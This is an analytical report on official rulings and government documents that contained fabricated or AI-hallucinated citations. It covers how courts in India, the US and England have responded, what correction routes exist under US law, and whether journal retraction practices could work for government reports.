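The tribunal recalled its order in Buckeye Trust's case quickly, but the dispute over who should rehear the case took far longer. One of the members behind the first order planned to hear the case again, and the trust feared bias. It asked the tribunal's president for a different bench and asked the Karnataka High Court to stop the hearing in the meantime. *Buckeye Trust v. Registrar, ITAT (Karnataka High Court)* (2025) records that the president had reassigned the case by September 18, more than eight months after the recall.

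On July 2, 2026, India's Supreme Court took a much stricter approach in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*. A company tribunal in Mumbai had allowed a bank to start insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed a loan. The tribunal cited six judgments. The justices checked all six and found that three did not exist. The other three were real, though one was cited under the wrong name, and none contained the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted. The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

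On the first appeal, the appellate tribunal had repeated the list of six cases in its own judgment and upheld the order. The false precedents so stood for 22 months, until a lawyer for one of the company's directors raised the problem in the Supreme Court.

The justices held that a decision based on fabricated precedents "is no decision at all", and that courts must set it aside even if the false material had no direct bearing on the result. The justices cancelled both rulings, expressed no view on the loan, and told the tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks.

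The court applied this rule to a government order in September. A customs officer in Surat had imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on a man accused of passing off natural diamonds as lab-grown. Datta (2026) found in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* that the officer had cited nonexistent cases and drawn false conclusions from real ones. A high court had upheld the penalty, but the Supreme Court cancelled both decisions without considering whether the man had broken the law. Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* lists another Indian case, *Gummadi Usha Rani*, in which a trial court relied on AI-fabricated precedents.

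### Whether one false citation should undo a ruling

The Indian rule is simple to apply because a losing party doesn't have to prove that the judge would have decided differently without the invented case, which is nearly impossible for an outsider to show. The rule also gives judges a strong reason to check their sources.

But the Indian rule penalizes the winning party for an error that may not have been its fault. If a tenant wins a case on the wording of the lease, and the judge adds one invented precedent on a point the landlord never disputed, the tenant has to start again. A landlord who wants to delay has a strong incentive to search the ruling for a single bad citation.

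An amended opinion would be fairer in that example, because the wording of the lease supports the result by itself. It would not have been enough in *Shahid*, where both cited cases were fictitious. It would also be a poor choice in *Payne*, where at least 11 citations were faulty and the defendant was serving a life sentence. A court could presume that a ruling with an invented precedent can't stand, and let the winner rebut that by showing that the result follows from undisputed facts and real law. If the court sets the ruling aside, a short deadline like the one in *Singh* limits the burden on the winner.

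The courts also differed on who should decide the case again:

| Ruling | Where the false material came from | Who decides again |
|---|---|---|
| CorMedix | An intern who used ChatGPT | The same judge |
| Mississippi restraining order | A draft by a clerk who used Perplexity | The same judge |
| *Shahid* | Apparently the husband's lawyer, AI suspected | The trial court, after a new hearing |
| *Payne* | A prosecutor who used AI | The trial court, without a draft from either side |
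| Buckeye Trust | Unknown, AI suspected | A different bench |
| *Singh* | The tribunal's own research, according to the bank | The same tribunal |
| *Gadiya* | A customs officer's order | A different officer of the same rank |

A new decision-maker has no earlier conclusion to defend, but needs time to learn the case from the beginning. An interim order such as Wingate's may last only weeks, so it makes sense for the same judge to fix it quickly. For a final decision that cites invented authorities, the choice in *Gadiya* is better, and it would have spared Buckeye Trust a second lawsuit.

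### Rules on judges' use of AI

US federal judges received interim guidance on AI on July 31, 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it for the Senate in October. Under the guidance, judges and their staff should not delegate deciding a case to AI. They should verify everything AI produces, remain accountable for the result and consider whether to disclose that they used it. Individual courts can decide which tasks to allow AI for.

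The summary covers preventing errors but gives no procedure for correcting a ruling. The committee on civil procedure also had no AI proposals before it at that time, so federal judges had to rely on the general rules, which let them choose between a footnote like Neals's and a full explanation. The office did not systematically track what judges do about AI problems in court filings either.

Without such a system, the parties have to find the errors. After the October letters, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advised litigants to check every ruling that goes against them, since this costs less than an appeal. That is good advice for a company with a law firm, but a person without a lawyer may not have access to the databases needed to check. The winning side has little reason to look.

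India has proposed going further. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published as a draft for comment in June 2026, would bar judges from using a hallucination as an excuse for a plainly wrong decision. The draft also provides for complaints and a database of AI incidents. The rules were still a draft in September, so the binding instruction on what to do with a ruling that contains fabrications comes from *Singh*.

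The draft requires officials to take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but one clause would weaken this duty by letting the person responsible skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. This exception is hard to justify for precedents, because looking up a case takes a few minutes and the court in *Singh* would cancel a ruling over a single invented precedent.

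## Legal routes when an agency does not correct

If a US federal agency does not correct a false source in one of its documents, the person who found it has two main legal routes. They can request a correction under the Information Quality Act, which covers most of what agencies publish, but courts have almost never enforced such a request. They can also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which can stop the agency from acting, but only if the document contains a decision that affects them.

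### Requests under the Information Quality Act

Congress passed the Information Quality Act in December 2000 as a short section of a spending law. The act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, to write guidelines on the quality of official information, and it required each agency to let "affected persons" seek corrections. Agencies usually read that phrase broadly, so a doctor who relies on a federal report about asthma drugs would normally qualify, as would a researcher whose name appears on an invented study.

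The requester, who has the burden of proof, identifies the passage, explains how it breaks the guidelines, describes how the error affects the requester, and proposes a correction. Under the guidelines, information that has passed independent peer review is presumed objective, but the requester can rebut that presumption.

A complaint about a fabricated citation is easier to prove than most, because agencies are expected under the guidelines to identify their sources so that readers can judge them. A journal's table of contents and a letter from the supposed author should be enough to show that the cited paper does not exist. If the source is real but does not support the agency's claim, the requester should quote the claim next to the passage it relies on.

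Each agency sets its own deadlines. HHS aims to answer a request within 60 days but can take longer if it gives a reason. The requester then has 30 days to appeal, and HHS aims to decide the appeal within another 60. In 2019 OMB told agencies to answer requests within 120 days unless the requester agrees to an extension, and to give appeals to officials who had no part in the first answer.

Under the HHS timetable, a dispute can last 150 days without anyone missing a deadline. If someone had asked HHS to correct the MAHA report on May 30, 2025, the day after NOTUS exposed its false sources, the final answer might have come on October 27, well after the strategy planned for August.

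Winning may not achieve much either, because the guidelines let the agency decide how much correction is appropriate. An agency could accept that a study doesn't exist and replace only the citation. The requester should therefore ask for specific changes, such as deleting the claim, rechecking the figures that depend on it and publishing a correction notice. The guidelines don't cover press releases, where false claims often reach the most people.

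### How courts have treated refusals

In the leading case, *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), an industry group called the Salt Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce sued after a federal health institute refused to correct its statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. Without such a right, the groups had suffered no injury that a court could remedy.

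Most courts have since agreed. In *Prime Time v. Vilsack* (2010), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided a tobacco company's case on narrower grounds and left the question open. But in 2015 the same court noted that almost every court to consider the question had found no enforceable rights.

A request can still be useful. Agencies post requests and their replies online, so any refusal is public. The agency also can't say later that nobody told it about the false source, which may help someone who sues over a decision based on the same document.

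### What the "gold standard science" order adds

President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* on May 23, 2025, the day after the MAHA report came out. The order's standards for federal science include reproducibility, transparency, openness about error and uncertainty, and unbiased peer review. It directs agencies to set up a process for handling alleged violations, run by a senior appointee chosen by the agency head, and to correct scientific information when they find a violation.

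An outsider can quote these standards in an Information Quality Act request, and an agency would struggle to argue that a study nobody can find is transparent or reproducible. But the order says it creates no right anyone can enforce in court, and the appointee who judges a complaint may report to the person who approved the document. The order also didn't prevent the false citations in the teen pregnancy notices, which HHS published 13 months later.

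### When a court can review an agency's decision

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". The judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, not whether the policy is the best one. An agency fails this test if its explanation contradicts the evidence it had, if it ignores an important part of the problem, or if it relies on factors Congress didn't want it to consider.

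A false source can matter in court because the court judges a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The agency can't defend the decision by finding a replacement citation afterwards. It has to make a new decision that relies on a real study. In a full review, the agency also has to produce the evidence it considered, and it can't produce an article that doesn't exist.

The person suing needs a concrete injury, such as a lost grant, and the agency's action must be final. An action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the action has legal consequences. A reader who is merely misled by a report can't meet these conditions.

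### The teen pregnancy notices

Congress gave the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program $101 million for 2026. After administrative costs, three-quarters of the money goes to Tier 1 grants, which repeat programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The rest goes to Tier 2 grants, which test new ideas. Congress set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence education.

On June 23, 2026, HHS published a funding notice for each tier, offering about $72 million in total. Applicants had to include abstinence education and teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body works in a state of health. They also had to follow agency priorities against content that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors. Three days later, HHS ended nearly all existing five-year grants, which had two years left.

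Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State, and Planned Parenthood of the Heartland lost grants. They sued in July with SIECUS, a sex education organisation that works with grant recipients.

### The seven citations

The two notices cited seven articles in total. On July 4, a legal assistant for the plaintiffs searched for each one, as the lawyer Kate Talmor described in a declaration filed with Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The assistant found two immediately through Google. For the other five, the assistant checked the journal issue or publisher's archive, then the authors' publication lists.

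| Cited work | What the search found | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and others on causes of unintended pregnancy, *American Journal of Public Health*, pages 1–8 | No such article in the issue, whose print articles begin at page 388, or on Hall's CV | Fabricated |
| Klaus on abstinence and fertility awareness among at-risk teenagers, Life Issues Institute | Nothing by Klaus on the institute's website | Fabricated |
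| Polis and Zabin on fertility knowledge and pregnancy risk, *Contraception* | An article with a similar title in another journal, about young adults who believe they are infertile | Misattributed |
| Manhart and others on overlapping sexual relationships among adolescents, *American Journal of Public Health* | An article with a similar title in another journal, about city residents aged 18 to 39 | Misattributed and unsupported |
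| Sinai and others on fertility-awareness methods, *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health* | An article with a similar title in another journal, about how well these methods prevent pregnancy | Misattributed and unsupported |

The real title of Manhart's article ends in "Urban 18-39-Year-Olds", but in the notices it ends in "Adolescents". HHS used the article to support a statement about adolescents' sexual decisions, so the altered title made a study of adults look relevant.

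The errors were also concentrated in the notice where evidence mattered most. The Tier 1 notice, for programmes already proven to work, cited six of the seven articles, and five of the six were faulty. The only one without faults is a definition of "health promotion". In the Tier 2 notice, two of the four articles were faulty.

Talmor worked for the plaintiffs, but anyone can repeat the search using the issue numbers and web addresses in the declaration. The plaintiffs inferred that someone had probably used AI to draft the notices. HHS has not explained the errors, so this is unconfirmed.

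### The government's answer

The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Defendants Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on July 24, concentrated on whether the court could hear the case at all. The department argued that:

- disputes over cancelled grants are contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims
- the plaintiffs could not challenge notices under which they had not applied
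- a funding notice is only an invitation, and nothing is final until the agency awards a grant
- Congress had left the choice of recipients to the agency.

On the substance, HHS wrote that new administrations may change priorities and that a full discussion was "not possible in this emergency posture". Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) pointed out that HHS had not defended the citations. HHS could have admitted the errors and argued that the policy didn't depend on them.

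### The injunction of August 19

Judge Christopher Cooper held in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that the notices were final because they disqualified applicants whose programmes didn't fit the new terms, even though HHS had not yet chosen any winners. The plaintiffs didn't have to apply for grants they knew they couldn't get. This reasoning will help others who want to challenge a funding notice before the money is awarded.

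Cooper then found that the policy was probably arbitrary and capricious, for several reasons:

- HHS had not defined terms such as "normalize", so applicants could not tell what it had banned.
- It gave no evidence or explanation for requiring abstinence education in every programme, although the plaintiffs had submitted evidence that teaching abstinence alone doesn't work.
- It required body literacy everywhere while admitting a "near absence" of national standards for teaching it.
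- It dropped its own method for identifying proven programmes and cut Tier 1 grants from five years to two, without acknowledging that it was changing course.

The accompanying *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from carrying out the policy until the case ends. In the opinion, Cooper suggested that HHS could reissue the notices under the earlier terms. The order did not require HHS to correct the citations or tell readers about them.

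### What the court declined to order

Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants, which the news site Common Dreams puts at about $67 million. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims against the government for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. Judges disagree about whether grants like these count as contracts, and Cooper expected an appeals court to settle the question soon.

The three plaintiffs that had lost grants had shown serious harm, but their claims over those grants may belong in the other court. SIECUS could probably sue in Cooper's court because it had no contract with the government, but the harm it had shown was mostly lost membership fees. Neither claim was enough to restore the grants for now.

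HealthDay's headline, "Grants spared for now after judge finds HHS used fake sources", gives the wrong impression. The injunction let the plaintiffs compete for future money on the old terms, but Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had already begun laying off staff.

### What has happened since

Cooper gave both sides until September 1 to propose a schedule for the rest of the case. Two days after that deadline, government lawyers discussed the ruling in a reply brief filed in another case, *Defendants Combined Reply re Motion to Dismiss* (2026). One of its headings is "Hennepin County Illustrates What This Case Lacks", which suggests that they want other courts to treat the ruling as a special case.

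NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported on September 24 that HHS had not spent most of the money, with days left in the fiscal year. In *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*, Fitzgerald (2026) reported on October 22 that Hennepin County's lawyers now allege that HHS awarded programme funds to a contractor with links to Trump, unusually quickly and out of public view. If they are right, the injunction stopped the notices but did not stop HHS from redirecting the money.

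### Whether the false sources decided the case

The false citations take up part of one paragraph in a 61-page opinion, and the result would almost certainly be the same without that passage. The vague terms and unexplained changes are unrelated to the footnotes, and Cooper's doubts about body literacy also rested on HHS's admission that standards were lacking.

An earlier case supports this conclusion. In October 2025 Beryl Howell, another judge in the same court, cancelled an HHS policy notice that contained many of the same conditions, finding it vague and unexplained. As Cooper describes it, false citations played no part in that ruling.

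The statute mattered more, though indirectly. Cooper wrote that parts of the policy appeared to break the law, for example because nobody can repeat a proven body literacy programme if none exists, but left those questions for later. The statute still shaped the finding that HHS had acted arbitrarily, because Congress had asked for programmes "proven effective". HHS therefore needed evidence, and the false citations helped show that it had little. If Congress had let HHS fund whatever it liked, they might have had no legal effect.

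The case is therefore weak support for the claim that a fabricated citation is enough to overturn an agency's decision. The ruling is also preliminary, HHS barely contested the evidence, and Cooper warned that the conclusions might change.

A better test would be a clear, lawful condition that an agency justified with a single invented study. The agency would probably argue that the error was harmless, since the APA requires courts to consider whether an error caused harm. The other side could reply that without the study the agency had given no reason at all. That reply is strong if the study was the only support for the condition, but much weaker if the agency also cited five real studies.

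### Routes outside the United States

English courts have a test that fits fabricated sources well. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), an asylum tribunal had declined to consider reports that appeared between its hearings and its decisions. The Court of Appeal held that a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful under four conditions:

1. The decision-maker was wrong about an existing fact, which includes being wrong about what evidence is available.
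2. The true position is uncontentious and can be checked objectively.
3. The person complaining was not responsible for the mistake.
4. The mistake played a material part in the reasoning, though it need not have been decisive.

A nonexistent study easily meets the second condition, and the fourth is easier for the challenger to meet than a requirement to prove that the result would have been different. But anyone seeking judicial review in England must act promptly and within three months, whereas the usual limit for an APA lawsuit is six years. The Indian rule applied in *Gadiya* is even stricter on agencies, because the false source need not have affected the decision.

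Britain's statistics regulator, the UK Statistics Authority, can consider complaints about official documents that do not make a decision. In January 2024 the government said it had cleared a backlog of older asylum applications, although about 4,500 cases were still undecided. Opposition politicians complained to the authority, and within weeks its chair, Robert Chote, replied in a public letter that people might feel misled by the claim. The complainants didn't need a lawyer or have to show that they had been personally harmed. But the authority could not order ministers to withdraw the claim, and because it deals with statistics, an invented legal case or quotation would normally fall outside its work.

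People in the EU can complain to the European Ombudsman about an EU body such as ENISA. They must contact the body first and complain within two years of learning the facts. The Ombudsman can investigate and recommend a correction but can't impose one. This route would suit a complaint about ENISA's vague revision log, which would concern how the agency handled the error rather than a decision.

### Documents that decide nothing

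An official report can influence policy for years even if no court can review it. In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency published a report that classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer. Tobacco companies sued, and in 1998 a district judge cancelled parts of the report, partly because the agency had been selective with its evidence. An appeals court threw the case out in 2002 because the report had no direct legal consequences. That meant it was not a final action that a court could review, regardless of the quality of its evidence.

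US courts would probably decline to review the MAHA report for the same reason. If courts elsewhere took a similar view, they would probably also decline to review ENISA's threat surveys and most consultants' reports. South Africa's draft AI policy was not final either. The police report on the Maccabi Tel Aviv match only advised the group that decided to exclude the fans, so a legal challenge would normally have to target the group's decision.

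Someone who finds a false source in an official document can ask for a correction, complain to a regulator or ombudsman where one exists, and then watch for a decision that relies on the document. If a department later cuts a grant because of the document, the person who loses the money can sue. A dated correction request that the department ignored would help show that it knew the source was false when it made the decision.

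## Which journal retraction practices work for government documents

Journals have an established way of declaring an article unreliable, even though an article has no more legal force than a government report that a court declines to review. Governments could copy much of this process, but some of it depends on things that many governments lack, such as an editor who can overrule the author. Journals also often act slowly or not at all.

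### From a concern to a notice

Walsh, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining the Integrity of the Biomedical Research Record*, describe how biomedical journals handle a doubtful article. Practice varies, but a typical case goes like this:

1. *Someone raises a concern.* It may be an author, the author's university or a stranger, who can email the editor or post anonymously on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers.
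2. *The editor hears the authors.* The editor decides whether the concern is credible, asks the authors to respond and may contact their university, which usually holds the research records.
3. *The editor warns readers if the inquiry will be long.* The warning is an *expression of concern*, a public notice that an article may be unreliable.
4. *The editor decides* whether to leave the article alone, correct it or retract it.
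5. *The journal publishes a notice*, links it to the article and informs the databases that list the article.

An editor can retract an article over its authors' objections. Under JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, editors should try to agree on the wording of the notice with the authors but publish it even without agreement. Walsh and colleagues, who have dealt with journals as research integrity officers, report that editors often wait for every author to agree, which can take months or years. US journals have no federal legal duty to review doubts about data, so a university that has found a paper unreliable can only ask for a retraction.

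Blizovsky illustrates the delay with a September 2021 article in *Scientific Reports* claiming that an exploding asteroid had destroyed Tall el-Hammam, an ancient city near the Dead Sea. The journal published a critique of the data analysis in 2022 but did not retract the article until April 2025.

Journals also disagree about whom to ask first. COPE usually advises starting with the authors. Walsh and colleagues would start with the university, so it can secure the data before anyone changes or deletes them. When a citation is fabricated, the chat log is the evidence most at risk. A government office should therefore copy the drafting records before questioning whoever wrote the passage.

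### COPE's criteria

COPE revised its retraction guidelines in August 2025 and issued separate guidance on expressions of concern. Kristin Inman of the American Physiological Society drew up an unofficial workflow from the two documents for the Science Editor article *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. The table follows that workflow.

| Notice | When an editor uses it |
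|---|---|
| Correction | A small error doesn't affect the conclusions and has no link to misconduct |
| Expression of concern | The concerns are significant and credible, but the evidence is inconclusive, an investigation is still open, or the authors can't yet supply what the editor needs |
| Retraction | There is clear evidence of unreliable, fabricated or misrepresented findings, or of misconduct such as plagiarism or compromised peer review |
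| Retraction | Nobody can verify who wrote the article, or there are serious doubts about who is accountable for the research |
| Retraction | The article reviews other studies, and its conclusions rely on work that journals have since corrected or retracted |

According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's definition of misrepresentation now includes "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)". Under the guidelines, editors should retract an article as soon as they are convinced it is seriously flawed, even if the authors don't cooperate or a university is still investigating. Andrew Grey, a researcher in Auckland who has exposed many faulty papers, welcomed this but found the advice on timing too vague, and wanted retraction notices published within a few weeks of the decision. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir,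 said inquiries vary too much in length for a fixed deadline.

Two grounds for retracting journal papers suit official documents well. The first is that the findings are unreliable, which readers of a ministry's report need to know as much as readers of a journal do. The second, that a review relies on retracted work, may be even more useful to governments, because officials routinely base new documents on earlier ones.

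Other grounds for retraction don't suit government documents. COPE lets editors retract an article for duplicate publication, but a ministry that repeats its own paragraphs in three reports has misled nobody. Compromised peer review is another ground, but many official reports were never peer reviewed. The ground on undisclosed AI use is too strict if a government applies it literally. ENISA used AI to edit its threat survey without saying so in the text, so the survey would qualify for retraction even if every link had worked. Retracting it would take away the agency's own incident figures over a failure that a disclosure could fix. The rule makes more sense for journals, whose authors claim personal credit for the work.

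COPE's threshold for a public warning is also too high for most government cases. COPE recommends an expression of concern if an inquiry will take "some time (eg several months)", but an office can confirm that a source does not exist and post a holding notice within days. COPE's guidance on how a warning can end is more useful. The editor may find that nothing needs changing, publish a correction or retraction, or be unable to resolve the matter, in which case the warning can stay permanently. An office could use a permanent warning when a contractor has lost its records and nobody can check one table in an otherwise sound report.

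### Retracting and replacing a text

Some journals also "retract and replace" an article when an honest error runs through it but the authors can redo the analysis. The journal retracts the first version, has the new one reviewed and links the two.

In *Corrections and Retractions NAS remarks*, Cohen (2025) told the National Academies' committee about a *Journal of Health and Social Behavior* article with a coding error that other researchers had found. The journal lists the article as retracted, and the corrected paper was published under the same title. The *American Sociological Review* published only corrections for two articles with coding errors, although the results changed and only some of the hypotheses were still supported. The authors had found these errors themselves. Three articles can't establish a pattern, but editors may be choosing the milder notice to reward honesty. If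 so, the type of notice would be a poor guide to how much of a paper was wrong.

Retracting and replacing a government report suits cases in which much of the material is sound but an important part has lost its evidence. The White House replaced the text of the MAHA report without telling readers to stop using the first version. South Africa withdrew its document, but the replacement is still months away. A ministry that wants to do both needs someone outside the original team to review the new version, because the original team may change only the footnotes.

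### How a retraction reaches other databases

The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US body that sets standards for libraries and publishers, deals with what happens after an editor has decided. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) makes the publisher responsible for these changes:

- The word "RETRACTED:" goes before the title, with a colon so that nobody confuses it with an article about, for example, retracted teeth.
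- The PDF gets a watermark, the date of retraction on its first page and a running header that repeats the date.
- The article and the notice link to each other, preferably at the top of the web page.
- Anyone can read the notice without paying.
- The publisher notifies the databases and archives that received the article, and considers telling others, such as the authors' funders and the person who raised the concern.

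Most of these practices depend on *metadata*, the structured description of a document that software reads. NISO lists 23 pieces of metadata for a retracted article and 20 for the notice, with eight essential in each case. A library catalogue that receives this information can show "RETRACTED:" in its search results and in any reference that a reader downloads. A watermark alone can't do that, because a person has to open the file to see it.

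Publishers send metadata to Crossref, a registry that issues DOIs and shares the records with other services. Staff at the Retraction Watch Database instead track retractions across publishers' websites, and anyone can download the results through Crossref. Such a register can also reveal patterns. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), an article on the publisher MDPI's blog, groups downloaded records of retractions reported in 2025 by cause, and the causes include problems linked to generative AI.

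### What journals do about fabricated references

The table does not list nonexistent references as a ground, so editors have to decide whether a false reference is a small error or a sign that the article is unreliable. COPE held an online forum on the problem on June 22, 2026, according to AcademicJobs' *Understanding the COPE Forum and Its Focus on Citation Practices*.

The clearest recent retraction is of an editorial on attacks on academic freedom in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. The journal's own editors, Anastasia Christou and Steve Lambert, wrote it, and it appeared in May 2026. It contained several fake references and other citation errors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026), and the publisher, Taylor & Francis, was investigating by early September. Taylor & Francis had retracted the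 editorial by November 19 because the editors could not explain how the errors got in, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

Taylor & Francis retracted the editorial even though it had no data to invalidate and its argument for academic freedom didn't depend on any one study. The missing explanation for the references seems to have mattered as much as the references themselves, which would fit COPE's ground for retraction about accountability. Draft policies, like editorials, argue for a position. A government that wants to keep a policy paper after finding several invented sources in it should at least be able to explain how they got there.

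In the best-documented recent correction, National Academies staff fixed wrong first names in the references of their own report. Retraction would have been excessive because the references were to real works that supported the text. A journal that found one fabricated citation in an aside could also reasonably publish a correction, as long as it checked the rest of the paper.

Many journals do neither. In November 2025 the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, a Springer Nature title, published a paper citing a nonexistent *Nature* article that it credited to a cofounder of Retraction Watch. The journal had still not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026). The *Lancet* audit showed that this is the usual outcome, so governments that copied what journals do in practice would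 correct very little.

Two other investigations had not ended when Retraction Watch reported on them. *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026) reports that an ecologist, who asked to remain anonymous for fear that the chapter's authors would retaliate, could not find a study on rewilding cited in a 2024 book. In November, Retraction Watch listed an investigation into papers with fake references by the editor in chief of a sports journal.

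Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* did more than the rules require by writing to the scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Any government office could do the same with a few emails. People named in a fabricated citation may otherwise learn of it from a reporter, as Katherine Keyes did with the MAHA report. They can also often tell the office immediately which of their real publications the writer might have meant.

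The physics repository arXiv will ban researchers from posting for a year if their manuscript contains AI-hallucinated references, according to ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*. The ban gives authors a strong reason to check their references before submitting, but it may also discourage them from reporting a fabricated citation they find afterwards.

### Separating reliability from blame

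The National Academies' 2026 report takes the opposite approach when people admit errors. The cell biologist Randy Schekman, who chaired its 14-member committee, said one of its two main aims was to lower the psychological barrier to correcting an honest mistake. The National Academies recommend that researchers treat correction as a normal part of science. They want editors to keep reliability reviews separate from misconduct inquiries, but they also ask journals and universities to share what they find.

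Under US rules for federally funded health research, a university investigating misconduct must decide whether a particular person probably fabricated, falsified or plagiarised something, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A study can be unreliable without anyone being guilty of misconduct, so a journal editor can decide whether to retract it before the university finishes. Universities used to worry that confidentiality rules stopped them from warning journals during an inquiry, but the US government clarified in 2024 that the rules allow this.

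Governments can adopt this principle without creating a new institution. One official checks the sources without waiting for another to resolve any disciplinary case.

The separation is incomplete even in journals, because COPE lists misconduct among the grounds for retraction. Readers therefore have some reason to suspect misconduct whenever a paper is retracted. Since 2016 several researchers, including Daniele Fanelli, have proposed up to five kinds of retraction to distinguish honest errors from misconduct. An article on Social Science Space argues that this would make things worse, because every retraction without the "honest" label would look like a finding of misconduct, and editors would have to judge people's conduct as well as their papers.

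Government offices should avoid that as well. They can label the document rather than the person, using terms such as "fabricated citation" that leave open who was at fault. But if every case gets the same label, readers can't tell whether a department concealed the error for a year before correcting it. They deserve to know, and giving the date of the first warning is a factual way to tell them.

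The Academies also want journals to look for errors before anyone complains, for instance by reviewing everything they have published or monitoring the websites where readers post concerns. They want universities to set up a public email address for concerns. C. K. Gunsalus, a specialist in research ethics, called the timetable and the active searches wise and useful, but warned that some of the other recommendations repeat norms that are hard to enforce. A government code that told officials to value accuracy would also be hard to enforce if nobody had the job of checking.

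### What each practice requires

The practices below come from journals, and each one works only under certain conditions.

| Practice | What it presupposes | Whether governments have it |
|---|---|---|
| An independent editor | Someone who didn't write the text and can correct or withdraw it | Appeal courts have this power over rulings, but most ministries approve and judge their own reports |
| A permanent identifier | A number and web address that survive changes to the website | Official journals and courts do, but many reports are only files on a website |
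| A marked original | Control of the main copy and the will to leave it online | They have the control, but several bodies removed the text instead |
| A published reason | Someone who knows what went wrong and is free to explain it | Often, unless a contractor has the records |
| A shared register | Identifiers, a common format and a body that collects the notices | Not for ordinary reports |

### An independent editor

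A minister who has launched a report has more to lose from withdrawing it than a journal editor has from retracting someone else's article. Critics of a retraction rule for governments can reasonably object that ministers would be judging their own work.

Journals have the same problem when editors write for their own pages. For the editorial on academic freedom, the publisher took over the decision. A government could likewise give the check to a body that doesn't report to the minister, such as a national audit office or a statistics regulator. The US executive order on science provides less independence, since the agency's own head chooses the appointee who handles complaints.

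Another objection is that an unelected reviewer should not be able to cancel an elected minister's document. Splitting the powers can address this. The reviewer decides whether the sources exist and support the text, and publishes the finding. The minister then decides whether to correct the document, withdraw it or keep it with the finding attached. Readers still get most of what an independent editor would give them, because anyone can check whether an article exists without taking a view on the policy. The split works less well when experts disagree about what a real study shows.

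A body that lacks independence may also take down a text that nobody has shown to be wrong. In August 2026 the National Academies announced a review of how they had produced a chapter on climate science in a reference manual for judges. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reported that President Trump had threatened their funding over educational material about climate change. The Academies' presidents affirmed their support for climate science around the same time. *Top Science Body Deletes Climate Chapter From Judges’ Manual* (Zraick, 2026) reported that the chapter would not appear on the Academies' website during the review. The dispute did not involve AI or invented sources, but it suggests what could happen to a government's own scientists if ministers could "retract" reports on vague grounds.

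A new government might want to retract its predecessor's reports. A rule can limit this by requiring the retraction notice to identify specific faults, with page numbers, that any reader could confirm. Ministers could still drop a policy they disliked, but they would have to call it a change of policy.

### A permanent identifier

A DOI leads to the right page even after the publisher reorganises its website, as long as someone keeps the DOI record up to date. Databases also need the DOI to match a notice to the right document, because many documents share titles such as "Annual Report".

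Some official texts already have identifiers. A US court ruling has a case number and a place on the docket, and a *Federal Register* document has its own number. But a report that a ministry posts as a PDF may have only a web address, and the MAHA report's address led to different texts on different days. Ministries can fix this cheaply by registering DOIs, as many publishers of official research do, or by asking the national library to assign identifiers.

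Identifiers help only if an office uses them carefully. NISO found that some publishers give a retraction notice the same DOI as the article, so software can't tell the two apart. Others delete the article's record instead of updating it. The notice needs its own identifier, and so do any supporting files. One of the two corrections in the *American Sociological Review* linked to a reanalysis on a website, and Cohen found that the link no longer worked.

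### A marked original

NISO's marking rules need very little adaptation. Any office that can edit a PDF can put a label before the title and a dated header on every page. "WITHDRAWN FOR ERRORS:" would be a clearer label than "withdrawn" alone, which on GOV.UK usually means that guidance is out of date.

Institutions more often lack the willingness to keep a withdrawn document public than the technical skill. The World Bank took its report down, and the two US federal judges had their rulings removed from the docket. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, the guidance of a group of medical journal editors, requires retracted articles to stay public with a clear label. NISO treats removal as rare, and its examples of valid reasons include a court order, a risk to privacy or public health, and a missing licence, but not embarrassment. Even after a removal, the title, authors and other details stay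 online so that a reader with an old reference can find out what happened.

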